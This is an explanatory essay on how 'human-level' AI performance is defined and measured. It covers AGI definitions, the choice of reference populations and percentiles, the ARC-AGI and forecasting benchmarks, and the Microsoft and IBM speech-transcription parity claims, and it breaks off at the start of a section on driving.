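# What counts as human-level performance in AI: variation among people and differences in learning

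## What "human-level" means and why forecasters use it

AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, defines human-level AI as AI that can reproduce "everything a human can do, approximately". The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced a closely related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The term spread in the 2000s as a name for systems that work across many domains, in contrast to "narrow" programs that only play chess or filter spam. Most definitions of AGI require human-level ability, so in practice the two terms mean nearly the same thing.

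For a long time, competing directly with people was a minor aim in AI research. Computers beat people at arithmetic from the start, and *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) compares such a contest to racing a powered vehicle against a runner. Interest in competing with people grew when language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did well on intelligence tests designed for humans, even though much of their training was predicting the next word in a document.

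Money and reputations now depend on how AI is judged to compare with people. An agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025 tied some of Microsoft's rights to when OpenAI declares AGI, and required a panel of experts to verify the declaration. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

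### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. To compare a system with people, they also need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a particular group of people on the same tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving those people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. Researchers then often reduce the group's results to one number, such as the median or another percentile. Half the group scores above the median and half below, while a person at the 90th percentile did better than 90% of the group.

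ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, illustrates these terms. It consists of 135 small abstract games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco and gave them one attempt at each game they played. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because this median excludes people who got stuck, it is a harder standard to meet than the phrase "median human" suggests.

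Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that predicting text well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem and the training program rewards success, so the model doesn't need a worked example to copy. Developers now use reinforcement learning on all major general-purpose models to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

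A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Someone who predicts "human-level AI by 2035" has said little until they explain what they mean by "human-level."

### Three claims under one name

The most modest claim of human-level performance is that a system matches people on one task. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is an example. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a setup that let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who described the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His claim covers only the benchmark, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed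 mechanics and closed-ended goals.

A much larger claim is that a system matches people across all tasks, or at least all mental ones. Google DeepMind defines AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Others write "nearly all" or "every" instead of "most", and AI could take years longer to meet those definitions. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty co-authors tried to measure how close AI is to human level. According to the writer Benjamin Todd's summary in *Do we already have AGI?*, they listed ten cognitive capabilities, set the human level at 100%, and gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, a score of 57%. It came close to people on knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but fell far short on memory, speed, vision and hearing. Nobody could guess that profile from the total alone, and the same problem would remain for newer models,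 though they would score higher.

"Human-level" can also mean that AI can replace people at work for the same cost. OpenAI's charter comes close to this with "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd takes this to mean that, for almost any job, an employer would rather hire the AI. Price then matters as much as skill, and even the price of human work needs defining. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the electricity to run a participant's brain on grid power would cost 0.067 cents per game. The two figures differ by a factor of about 19,000. An employer would use the wage, while an engineer comparing the efficiency of brains and chips would use the electricity cost.

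Surveys of AI researchers have used a definition that combines the last two claims in their strictest form. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes tasks for which being human is an inherent advantage, such as serving on a jury, and it concerns what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them.

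### What AI Impacts found ambiguous

Even people who choose the same one of the three claims can mean different things by "human-level." AI Impacts lists several further points on which they can differ.

It is unclear whether an AI that reproduces a person's behaviour but costs ten billion dollars a year to run would count as human-level. It is also unclear which human traits matter. Hardly anyone requires the AI to look like a person. Most people have economically valuable skills in mind, and some care about a narrower set, such as the ability to do AI research.

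It is harder than it looks to define what counts as "reproducing" a skill. Suppose AI replaces every hairdresser and gives haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects but far cheaper. If that does not count as human-level, AI could take over everyone's work without ever reaching human level. If it does, the standard starts to look like "whatever a buyer prefers", which many ordinary machines already meet. It is also unclear how many human skills the definition should cover. Some diners will always want a human waiter, and a definition that requires those diners to accept a machine sets the bar too high to be useful. Another open question is whether the system must already have been built, and in what quantity and at what price it must be on sale.

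Of these, cost confuses forecasts most, because human-level AI at any cost and human-level AI at human cost could arrive at different times. The first is relevant to how the public will react, and to whether such a system might acquire resources illegally and cause destruction. The second matters for the labour market and for very fast economic growth. People often imagine the two arriving together, but the expensive version could plausibly come years before the affordable one. AI Impacts does not estimate how many years, since an early system might be much slower than a person as well as orders of magnitude more expensive.

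### The last skill sets the date

Even if everyone agreed on cost, a deeper problem would remain. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts observes that an AI's skills may develop independently and at different rates. If so, by the time the slowest skill reaches the human level and the system has the full set of human skills, the faster ones will have improved beyond that level. For example, a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been far better than any person at arithmetic.

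AI matches people at every skill only when the last skill reaches the human level, and the other skills have until then to keep improving. If translation reached the human level in 2020 and surgery did so in 2040, the first system to manage both would benefit from twenty more years of progress in translation. Skills would have no extra time to improve only if they all reached the human level at the same time. So the first system that is at least human-level at everything will be far better than people at many things, and most of us would call it superhuman.

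The argument rests on assumptions. Some skills have a ceiling (nobody can play noughts and crosses much better than a careful adult), and progress in one skill may improve others, which would narrow the gaps. But its central premise, that progress is uneven, has held up well since 2015. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in 2026 that the various definitions of AGI might have been met at about the same time if AI had progressed smoothly from preschooler to high schooler to PhD graduate. Instead, its abilities turned out to be "highly jagged", and she could point to serious people who said that AGI had already arrived and to others who put it a decade or more away.

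AI Impacts considers a looser standard, an AI "competitive with a human" that is better at some things and worse at others, but finds it hard to define usefully. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that measure a microscope might be superhuman. AI Impacts also admits that, under the strict standard, the effects people predict from human-level AI may begin before any system technically qualifies. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, makes the same criticism of HLMI, which "will come after the stuff we should pay attention to". Anyone who treats an HLMI date as the start of the disruption is therefore likely to expect it too late.

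### Can minds be ranked on one line?

Grace keeps the idea of a human level but warns that the name is misleading. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, go further and reject the scale behind the phrase, which places narrow AI low, people higher and superintelligence at the top.

The human level has been called a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people revise it whenever machines reach it. Chess was considered a pinnacle of intellect until computers played it well. The standard is vague because no one knows how to weigh strengths against weaknesses. One could assign a weight to each type of mental work and compute a total, but other weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different answer. It is arguably unprincipled because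 it treats the human pattern of abilities as the measure of intelligence in general. People learn languages easily and reason poorly about abstract propositions, and another species would have devised a different test.

In their view, better measurement would not fix the scale, because there may be no single quantity to measure. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no single correct way to combine performance across them. "Familiar" intelligence has a pattern of strengths and failures like our own. AI is "strange" intelligence, which can combine superhuman ability with mistakes that hardly any person would make. For example, an image classifier may fail on a picture with changes too slight for anyone to see. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general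 intelligence. An odd failure on one easy task therefore proves little about a system's wider ability, and neither does a high score on an IQ test.

This is a strong argument against saying that an AI is about as intelligent as a person overall, but a much weaker one against other uses of "human-level". A comparison on one task doesn't require weighing different abilities. Neither does Grace's standard, since a system that is at least as good as people at every task on a list will score at least as well overall, however the tasks are weighted. The main disagreement is about whether such a system will ever exist. Grace writes as though AI will eventually have the full set of skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ, in which case the strictest kind of human-level AI might never exist, however powerful AI became.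 On either view, there is no period in which AI and people compete as equals.

### Why keep the comparison

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects strongly to sloppy "human-level" claims but still calls comparison with people critical. The comparison helps determine when AI can automate tasks that people do now. It also helps explain risks to policymakers and the public, who have a sense of what a person can do but not of what a benchmark score means.

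Todd adds an economic reason. AI with a narrower range of skills than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, whereas AI that can do almost everything a person can do is more like an addition to the workforce, which could lead to explosive growth or to people losing control of events. AI Snake Oil's 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* disputes that there is any such turning point. It argues that AGI marks no discontinuity in what AI systems are or in their effects, so a company's announcement of it gives nobody a reason to act. Grace's argument lends this some support, because skills that mature at different times should also have effects at different times. Todd's point holds up better for particular sets of skills. AI that could do all of AI research might speed up its own development, even if it could not do unrelated work such as cutting hair. Todd and Toner both advise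 people to name milestones of that kind instead of AGI. These milestones still depend on a comparison with humans, because AI has automated research only if it can do the work without human researchers.

A claim of human-level performance needs to specify, among other things, which people the system is compared with. Todd observes that beating randomly selected humans is not very interesting, since employers do not fill most jobs by random selection, and a system can outperform the median member of the public and still be no use to a law firm. Stating performance as a percentile of a named group makes the comparison explicit while leaving the choice of group open.

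The other question is how the system learned the skill. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers learning as well as performance: the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, likewise holds that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. Two systems with the same score may have needed vastly different amounts of experience to reach it, which affects what each could do in a job where there is little to practise on.

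## Choosing which people set the bar

Someone who says that an AI "writes as well as people do" could mean as well as a randomly chosen adult, a working journalist or a Nobel laureate. To make the claim precise, they need to specify a reference population and a reference point. The reference population is the group that the baseline should represent, such as all adults or working professionals. The reference point is the position in that group that the AI must match, such as the median, the 99th percentile or the best person.

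Forecasters and benchmark designers mostly pick one of five bars, and each of them gives strange results on some tasks.

The average adult works well as a bar for skills that nearly everyone practises, such as following a conversation. It is useless for translating Finnish into Korean, because the average adult scores zero and a system that translated only a few phrases correctly would count as superhuman. Comparing the AI with trained workers who do the task for a living avoids this problem, but someone has to decide who counts as trained. If a hospital includes its first-year doctors in the baseline, the median drops and the same AI looks better.

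Experts are people whose credentials or track record put them well above ordinary practitioners. But expertise in a field doesn't guarantee a high score on a particular test of it. Romero and colleagues report that specialists average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, while the leading models score 85–88%. A model that outscores specialists on this test makes fewer mistakes on hard exam questions, but answering them is a small part of what specialists do.

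The best person is a clear bar in chess, where generations of tournaments have identified the champion. It is a less clear bar for tasks like writing insurance letters, where nobody has run a comparable search. For forecasting, the combined judgement of a crowd is a demanding bar because it is often more accurate than most of the crowd's members. This bar only works when people's answers can be combined, which rules out tasks like surgery.

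### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI in the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They noted that a popular definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, does not specify which people. They proposed a series of levels that do. An Emerging system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

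"Levels of AGI" rates performance separately from generality. A narrow system earns a level by reaching it on a single task, so the chess program Stockfish is rated Superhuman. A general system must reach the level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging overall, although they were already Competent at short essays and simple coding.

Above the Emerging level, the percentiles include only adults who have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the bar much higher for rare skills. If one adult in a thousand can do a task, the median person among them is at about the 99.95th percentile of all adults. A system that is only Competent at that task therefore outperforms a larger share of adults than an Exceptional system does at a skill everyone has.

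Comparing AI only with people who have the skill keeps it from outperforming the median at Finnish translation just because most people don't speak Finnish, but someone has to decide what counts as having a skill. That is fairly easy for fluency in English and harder for chess. If knowing the rules is enough, the median skilled adult is a casual player whom a simple program would easily beat, but if having the skill means playing in tournaments, the median is a much stronger player. With the same performance levels, a program could be rated Expert under the first definition and fall short of Competent under the second.

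The ladder is still useful for showing how far apart the common definitions of AGI are. Morris and colleagues think Competent (50th percentile) fits many of them best, but they match the definition in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional (99th percentile). The charter itself gives no percentile, and an employer might well settle for less than the 99th, since most people with jobs are well below that level in their trade.

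### A representative sample and ten faculties

Google DeepMind's second scheme, set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, instead calls for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States. DeepMind wants to sample widely, but it also wants people with the knowledge that real-world situations demand, and formal education usually supplies some of that.

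The tests also differ, in that they target ten cognitive faculties rather than tasks from working life. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, researchers work out what percentage of the human sample the AI outperforms. They do not add the ten results together, so a high score in reasoning does not hide a low score in memory.

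DeepMind describes three possible profiles. A system below the median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real-world settings. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many such settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty.

Far fewer than half of people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The real share is larger because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. An AI that passes the median bar on all ten therefore has a better all-round profile than the typical participant, and few participants, if any, would reach the 99th percentile on all ten. As in Grace's argument about skills that mature at different times, requiring an ordinary level at everything produces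 a system that isn't ordinary overall.

The two schemes can also give different results for the same system. An AI might outscore 99% of high-school graduates on reasoning and memory and still draft patents worse than the median patent lawyer. That failure would show up on the Levels ladder, which compares patent drafting with the work of people who can do it, but it might not show up in the cognitive profile. DeepMind calls testing a system on the work it will do "absolutely critical" before anyone deploys it in a specific setting, and doesn't offer the profile as a substitute.

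### Why the framework avoids the top score

DeepMind considered requiring the AI to match the highest human score in the sample on every faculty, but stopped at the 99th percentile because it is "difficult to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum value".

The top score depends on how many people took the test. A sample of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including anyone from the top 1 in 10,000, while a sample of 10,000 has about a 63% chance. So a developer could make the "best human" easier to beat by recruiting fewer people. The top score also comes from one participant, so that person's lucky guesses can raise the bar. The 99th percentile is more stable because about ten people in a sample of 1,000 score above it, so no single performance determines it, and the median is more stable than either.

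This weakness fully applies to the Superhuman level in "Levels of AGI". The label is safe for Stockfish because chess players have long competed to establish who is best. For a skill without a world championship, "better than 100% of humans" usually means better than everyone who was tested. DeepMind gives a similar warning even about its 99th-percentile profile, since no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

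### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues would replace such local reference groups with a single one, the population of the world. Most human baselines come from people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers (a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues documents the habit), and a system that beats one such group may lose to another. Romero and colleagues therefore rate each test item by p, the share of the world's population that would solve it. The item's level is

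L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. Each step up one level makes success B times rarer.

If 1 person in 100 solves an item, then p = 0.01. The item's level is 2 with a base of 10, because 10² = 100. Its level is log 100 / log 32, or about 1.3, with a base of 32, and about 2.8 with a base of 5.1. The item is equally rare in all three cases, and its level differs only because the base changes the size of the steps.

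The bases differ because the levels began as ratings. A language model reads each item and rates how much it demands of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, using written rubrics that run from 0 to 5 and above. Romero and colleagues then measure how quickly estimated human success falls as the rating rises. One step up in volume, which is roughly how much material an item contains, made success about 32 times rarer. The figure was 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition and 5.1 for knowledge. Without a correction, "level 3" would mean one person in about 33,000 on volume and one in about 133 on knowledge. The base was near 1 for comprehension and spatial reasoning, so a higher rating hardly made success rarer. The formula fails for these two because it divides by the logarithm of the base B, which is close to zero when B is close to 1.

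A scale like this makes differences near the top easier to see. The percentiles 99, 99.9 and 99.99 look almost the same, but with a base of 10 they are levels 2, 3 and 4. The level is also a property of the item, so it still applies when researchers retire a benchmark and write a harder one.

The weak point is p, the success rate for the whole world, because nobody has given these items to a random sample of humanity. The data come from school tests, a large British health study and online reasoning tests, and Romero and colleagues used language models to extrapolate from them. They gave each model the question, a description of the people who had taken the test and their success rate. The model then estimated the worldwide rate, allowing for age, schooling, language and how much people forget after they leave school.

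To check the method, they gave models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or younger participants, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test, which was already known. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions, the estimates missed by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Using the subgroup's own rate would have missed by about 7 points, so the models' estimates were more accurate. On TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren in mathematics and science, the average miss was 12 to 16 points, and the models' estimates correlated less well with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the raw subgroup rates did (0.83).

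TIMSS is the more worrying result because it spans many countries, as any scale for the whole world must. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the models have Western and English-speaking biases and that their errors grow with cultural distance. The logarithm adds to the problem by magnifying errors on items that few people solve, which are the ones that would separate a strong AI from the best people. An error of 3 percentage points hardly matters for an item that half the world solves, but if the true share is 1%, an estimate of 4% moves the item from level 2 to level 1.4.

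Letting language models set the bar for language models may also seem circular. Romero and colleagues reply that people can choose the average human foot as a unit of length and then use it to measure both feet and other objects. This is a fair defence of the unit, but it doesn't show that a language model has measured the unit correctly. The check on subgroups can't show that either, because nobody knows the true rate for the world. The scale is a good proposal, but its numbers are unreliable for now.

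### "Solvable by people" and solved by the average participant

A bar can also mislead when everyone agrees on the population, because the label doesn't show which reference point the designers used. For example, the leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, lists a human panel at 100%, which a reader would naturally misread as meaning that people get everything right.

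The 100% figure means that for every task, at least two of the people who tried it, typically nine or ten, solved at least part of it within two attempts. According to the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an average of about 4.8 participants solved each task in the set used to score AI systems on the leaderboard. Dividing 4.8 by 9 gives 53%, but the true average is probably lower, since some tasks had ten takers and some of the solutions were partial. The post's author knows of no individual who has scored 100% on that set. ARC Prize has published two other averages, 75% and 60%. The 75% apparently reflects a large pool of easier practice tasks, and it is unclear which tasks the 60% covers.

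OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, about level with the average participant, and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 85%. That second score is far above the average participant but 15 points below the "human panel", so it could accurately be reported as either above or below human performance.

ARC Prize's method of choosing tasks widens the gap between the two numbers. It kept a task only if at least two people solved it, and it discarded more than 300 that failed this test. Luck lets some hard tasks through, so the rule doesn't guarantee that every remaining task is within ordinary reach. If nine people try a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve, two or more of them will succeed about 26% of the time.

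The 407 participants may not have tried their hardest on every task either. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, on top of a fee for attending, so it made sense to skip difficult ones. Some tasks might also have more than one defensible answer, which would limit everyone's score, but the 85% result suggests that most tasks don't have this problem.

Human scores on the older ARC-AGI-1 show the same spread and are labeled more clearly. Online workers averaged 64% on its public evaluation tasks, although 99% of those tasks were each solved by at least one worker in ten. On the private tasks, two testers scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. A designer who wants to prove that the puzzles are fair is right to ask whether some person can solve them, but readers learn little from that standard about the typical person.

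### Individuals, medians and crowds

The bar is harder to choose in forecasting, because the strongest human performance usually comes from a group. For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Each participant began with 20 questions from a set of 200 about future events. The researchers scored only each group's median forecast for each question.

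The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. In 2024 the superforecaster median scored 0.096 and the public median 0.121. The best language model scored 0.122, but it had seen human crowds' predictions on some of the questions. The best model without those predictions scored 0.136.

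Taking the median of a group's forecasts raises the bar. Suppose five people give chances of 30%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95% to an event that then happens. Their individual scores average 0.157, but the median forecast of 70% scores better, at 0.09. Two of the five beat the median on this question, but a different two may well do so on the next. A "public" bar built from about 49 forecasts per question is therefore considerably harder to beat than the average member of the public. The superforecaster bar, built from about eight forecasts per question, is likewise harder to beat than a single superforecaster.

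By October 2025, AI had overtaken the public at forecasting. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that the public's median forecast had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year. Superforecasters still beat the best model, scoring 0.081 against its 0.101 on an adjusted Brier score, where lower is better. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, similarly found that models appeared to beat the human crowd on the forecasting platform Metaculus but fell well short of a group of experts.

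A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, objected that comparing one model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the AI. The reader argued that it would be fairer to compare one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd with a crowd. That objection is right for anyone asking how good a forecaster the model is, but someone deciding whether to pay for a panel of superforecasters would compare the AI with the panel.

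### Where AI forecasters stand now

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The strongest, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a search for recent information, which makes it somewhat like a crowd too. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) gives a p-value of 0.41 for the test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecaster median are equally accurate. This means the test found no significant difference, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison also depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

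Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, criticized this in *Not So Fast*. It complained that the human forecasts were collected once while the machines kept improving. It also objected that the people were "working largely alone", although superforecasters normally debate and update their forecasts, and teams do better than individuals. The first objection is sound, but the second is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see and discuss one another's forecasts from about halfway through their nine days.

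Another possible bar is the crowd in the prediction markets that supply half of the questions. The people and most of the AI systems could see the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that someone who just copied that price would have scored about 71 on the benchmark's index for market questions, where higher is better. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. This bar matters most to a buyer of forecasts, because the market price is free.

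The newest comparison, reported on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), uses people who are still competing. A team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

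That tournament supports three different conclusions. The best bot finished ahead of six of the ten professionals, so AI has passed the median professional but not the best one. When the bots and the professionals are compared as teams, they tie. The claim about the median professional needs some care, because that bot was selected as the best of 274, and part of its lead over the other bots is luck.

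AI has done better in other forecasting comparisons. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a competition for both bots and people, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. The experts Alexander consulted thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

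How far AI forecasting still has to go depends on which people it is compared with. The Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives a rough scale, partly guesswork, that puts the average person at 0, a crowd at 25, professional superforecasters at 35, the world's best team at 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster at about 100. It puts the best AI at 30, most of the way from the average person to the professionals but still below the best people. Wilson's results suggest that the gap to the professionals has since become very small.

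### Which bar for which purpose

The people who now do a job are the natural bar for predicting whether AI will replace them. An employer compares the AI with whoever would accept the position at that wage, usually someone near the middle of the trade in skill. The median of skilled adults from the Levels ladder is therefore a better guide than the average adult or the 99th percentile. The AI has to meet that bar on every part of the job that the employer can't give to someone else. Speed also matters, since an assistant that takes six hours to book the right flight is not much use.

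Scientific discovery needs a higher bar: the best specialists, or everything the whole field has managed so far. The average adult has never proved a new theorem, so beating the average adult at mathematics doesn't show whether AI can advance it. Unsolved problems are convenient tests because everyone who has tried them has failed, so no human sample is needed. Alexander recalls that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year, and counts this among their underestimates. De Neufville had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but dropped this doubt when they began to solve important open problems. Much of science is routine work, however, and for cleaning data or running standard analyses the bar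 is again a competent research assistant.

Danger has to be judged differently because an average can hide it. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could be dangerous if it became skilled at chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning. Such a system might look mediocre overall. For misuse, the most informative number is how many people could already do the harmful thing without AI. Romero's scale suits this question well, if someone can make its estimates reliable. At level 6 with a base of 10, one person in a million has the ability, or about 8,000 people worldwide. A publicly sold AI at that level would offer the ability to anyone with an account, even if it were still worse than the best of those 8,000 people.

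An AI that fails at one essential part of a job can't replace the worker, so its weakest abilities matter most when judging whether it can do the job. Its strongest abilities matter most when judging whether it could help someone do harm, because that person may need help with only one step and can supply the others. If the threat is an AI acting against an institution, such as a bank's security team, the bar is that whole team, with its tools and its ability to confer. Testing the AI against individual experts would make it look more dangerous than it is.

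## How human baselines are measured on a single task

After choosing which people an AI should match, researchers still have to give them the task and score their work. The result depends on how much time people get, how hard they try, what tools they have and who checks their answers. Speech transcription, driving and programming each have several measured human levels, and the same AI can be above one level and below another on the same task.

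### Transcribing telephone calls

Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. Speech researchers have used it since the 1990s. They score a transcript by its word error rate, which compares it with a reference transcript that counts as correct:

word error rate = (inserted + missing + wrong words) / (words in the reference)

Someone who drops two words of a 100-word passage and mishears three has an error rate of 5%.

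For years, papers cited 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no identifiable source, so they measured the rate themselves. Their employer, Microsoft, already sent recordings every week to a commercial transcription firm, where one person transcribed each recording and a second listened again and corrected mistakes. The researchers added the test calls to one week's recordings without telling the firm. The transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% and Microsoft's system had 5.8%, so the researchers announced human parity. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the error rates were 11.3% for the transcribers and 11.0% for the system.

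IBM's researchers doubted the human figure and ran their own test, described in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Their supplier picked four native speakers who had done well on earlier projects. Three of them transcribed the calls independently, listening to the audio three or four times and taking 12 to 14 minutes for each minute of speech. The fourth, a senior transcriber, then checked their work, spending about two more minutes per minute of speech.

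| Transcriber | Switchboard, first pass | Switchboard, after checking | CallHome, first pass | CallHome, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |

IBM treated the lowest human error rate measured on Switchboard, 5.1%, as the human level. Its own system had an error rate of 5.5%, so IBM announced a record but not parity with humans.

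The two companies had measured different things. Microsoft reported the results of the firm's routine work, done by transcribers who didn't know it was a test. IBM used a hand-picked group who followed detailed guidelines, and it reported the best result among three people. Microsoft's transcribers also heard short clips from one side of the call, as its system did, so they couldn't use the other speaker's words to work out an unclear phrase.

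IBM's conclusion depends heavily on comparing its system with the best transcriber. With an error rate of 5.5%, the system was already more accurate than one of the three checked transcripts and two of the three first passes. Microsoft's conclusion depends on a lead of 0.1 percentage points, or about 20 of the roughly 21,400 words in the Switchboard test. By comparison, the first passes of IBM's best and worst transcribers differed by about 170 errors. With so much variation between people, a gap of 20 words can't show which of two transcribers, human or machine, is better.

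Microsoft's figure better reflects the transcripts that companies were buying in 2016, while IBM's better reflects what a careful person can do. The choice between them matters much more on CallHome, where IBM's system had an error rate of 10.3%. That was lower than the rate for Microsoft's transcribers but higher than the rate for every one of IBM's, even before their transcripts were checked. Saon and colleagues attribute the difference between the two human figures to words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. They also note that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the data used to train the systems, which makes Switchboard an unusually easy test for machines.

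The reference transcript also contained errors. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a linguist to correct it and fixed several scoring rules. These changes lowered the error rate of a newer IBM research system from 4.6% to 2.3%, so about half of its apparent errors had come from the test. That drop was larger than the difference Microsoft and IBM had been arguing over, which was less than one percentage point.

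Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts of the same calls from human services and found error rates from 4.3% to 13.0%. Both extremes came from one company, TranscribeMe, which charged $2.75 a minute for a word-for-word transcript and $0.79 for a first draft. In all four human transcripts, about 97% of the words that people typed were correct. The cheaper ones mostly left words out, such as the repeated "I" of a speaker who stutters, and many customers wouldn't want those anyway. (Part of the gap may be technical, because the two worst transcripts didn't label the speakers and had to be scored differently.)

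The choice of error measure can change whether a machine scores better than people. Microsoft's commercial speech service had a lower word error rate than the human transcription service Rev (4.5% against 4.8%), but a smaller share of the words it produced were correct. IBM's research system beat all four human transcripts on both measures, though it had the advantage of receiving the calls already cut into separate utterances.

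### Three reference drivers

Driving has no equivalent of the reference text used to score transcription, flawed as that text is, so researchers count crashes. Most of them compare the crash rate of self-driving cars with that of the average human driver, which is the rate for all human driving in an area, including driving while drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.

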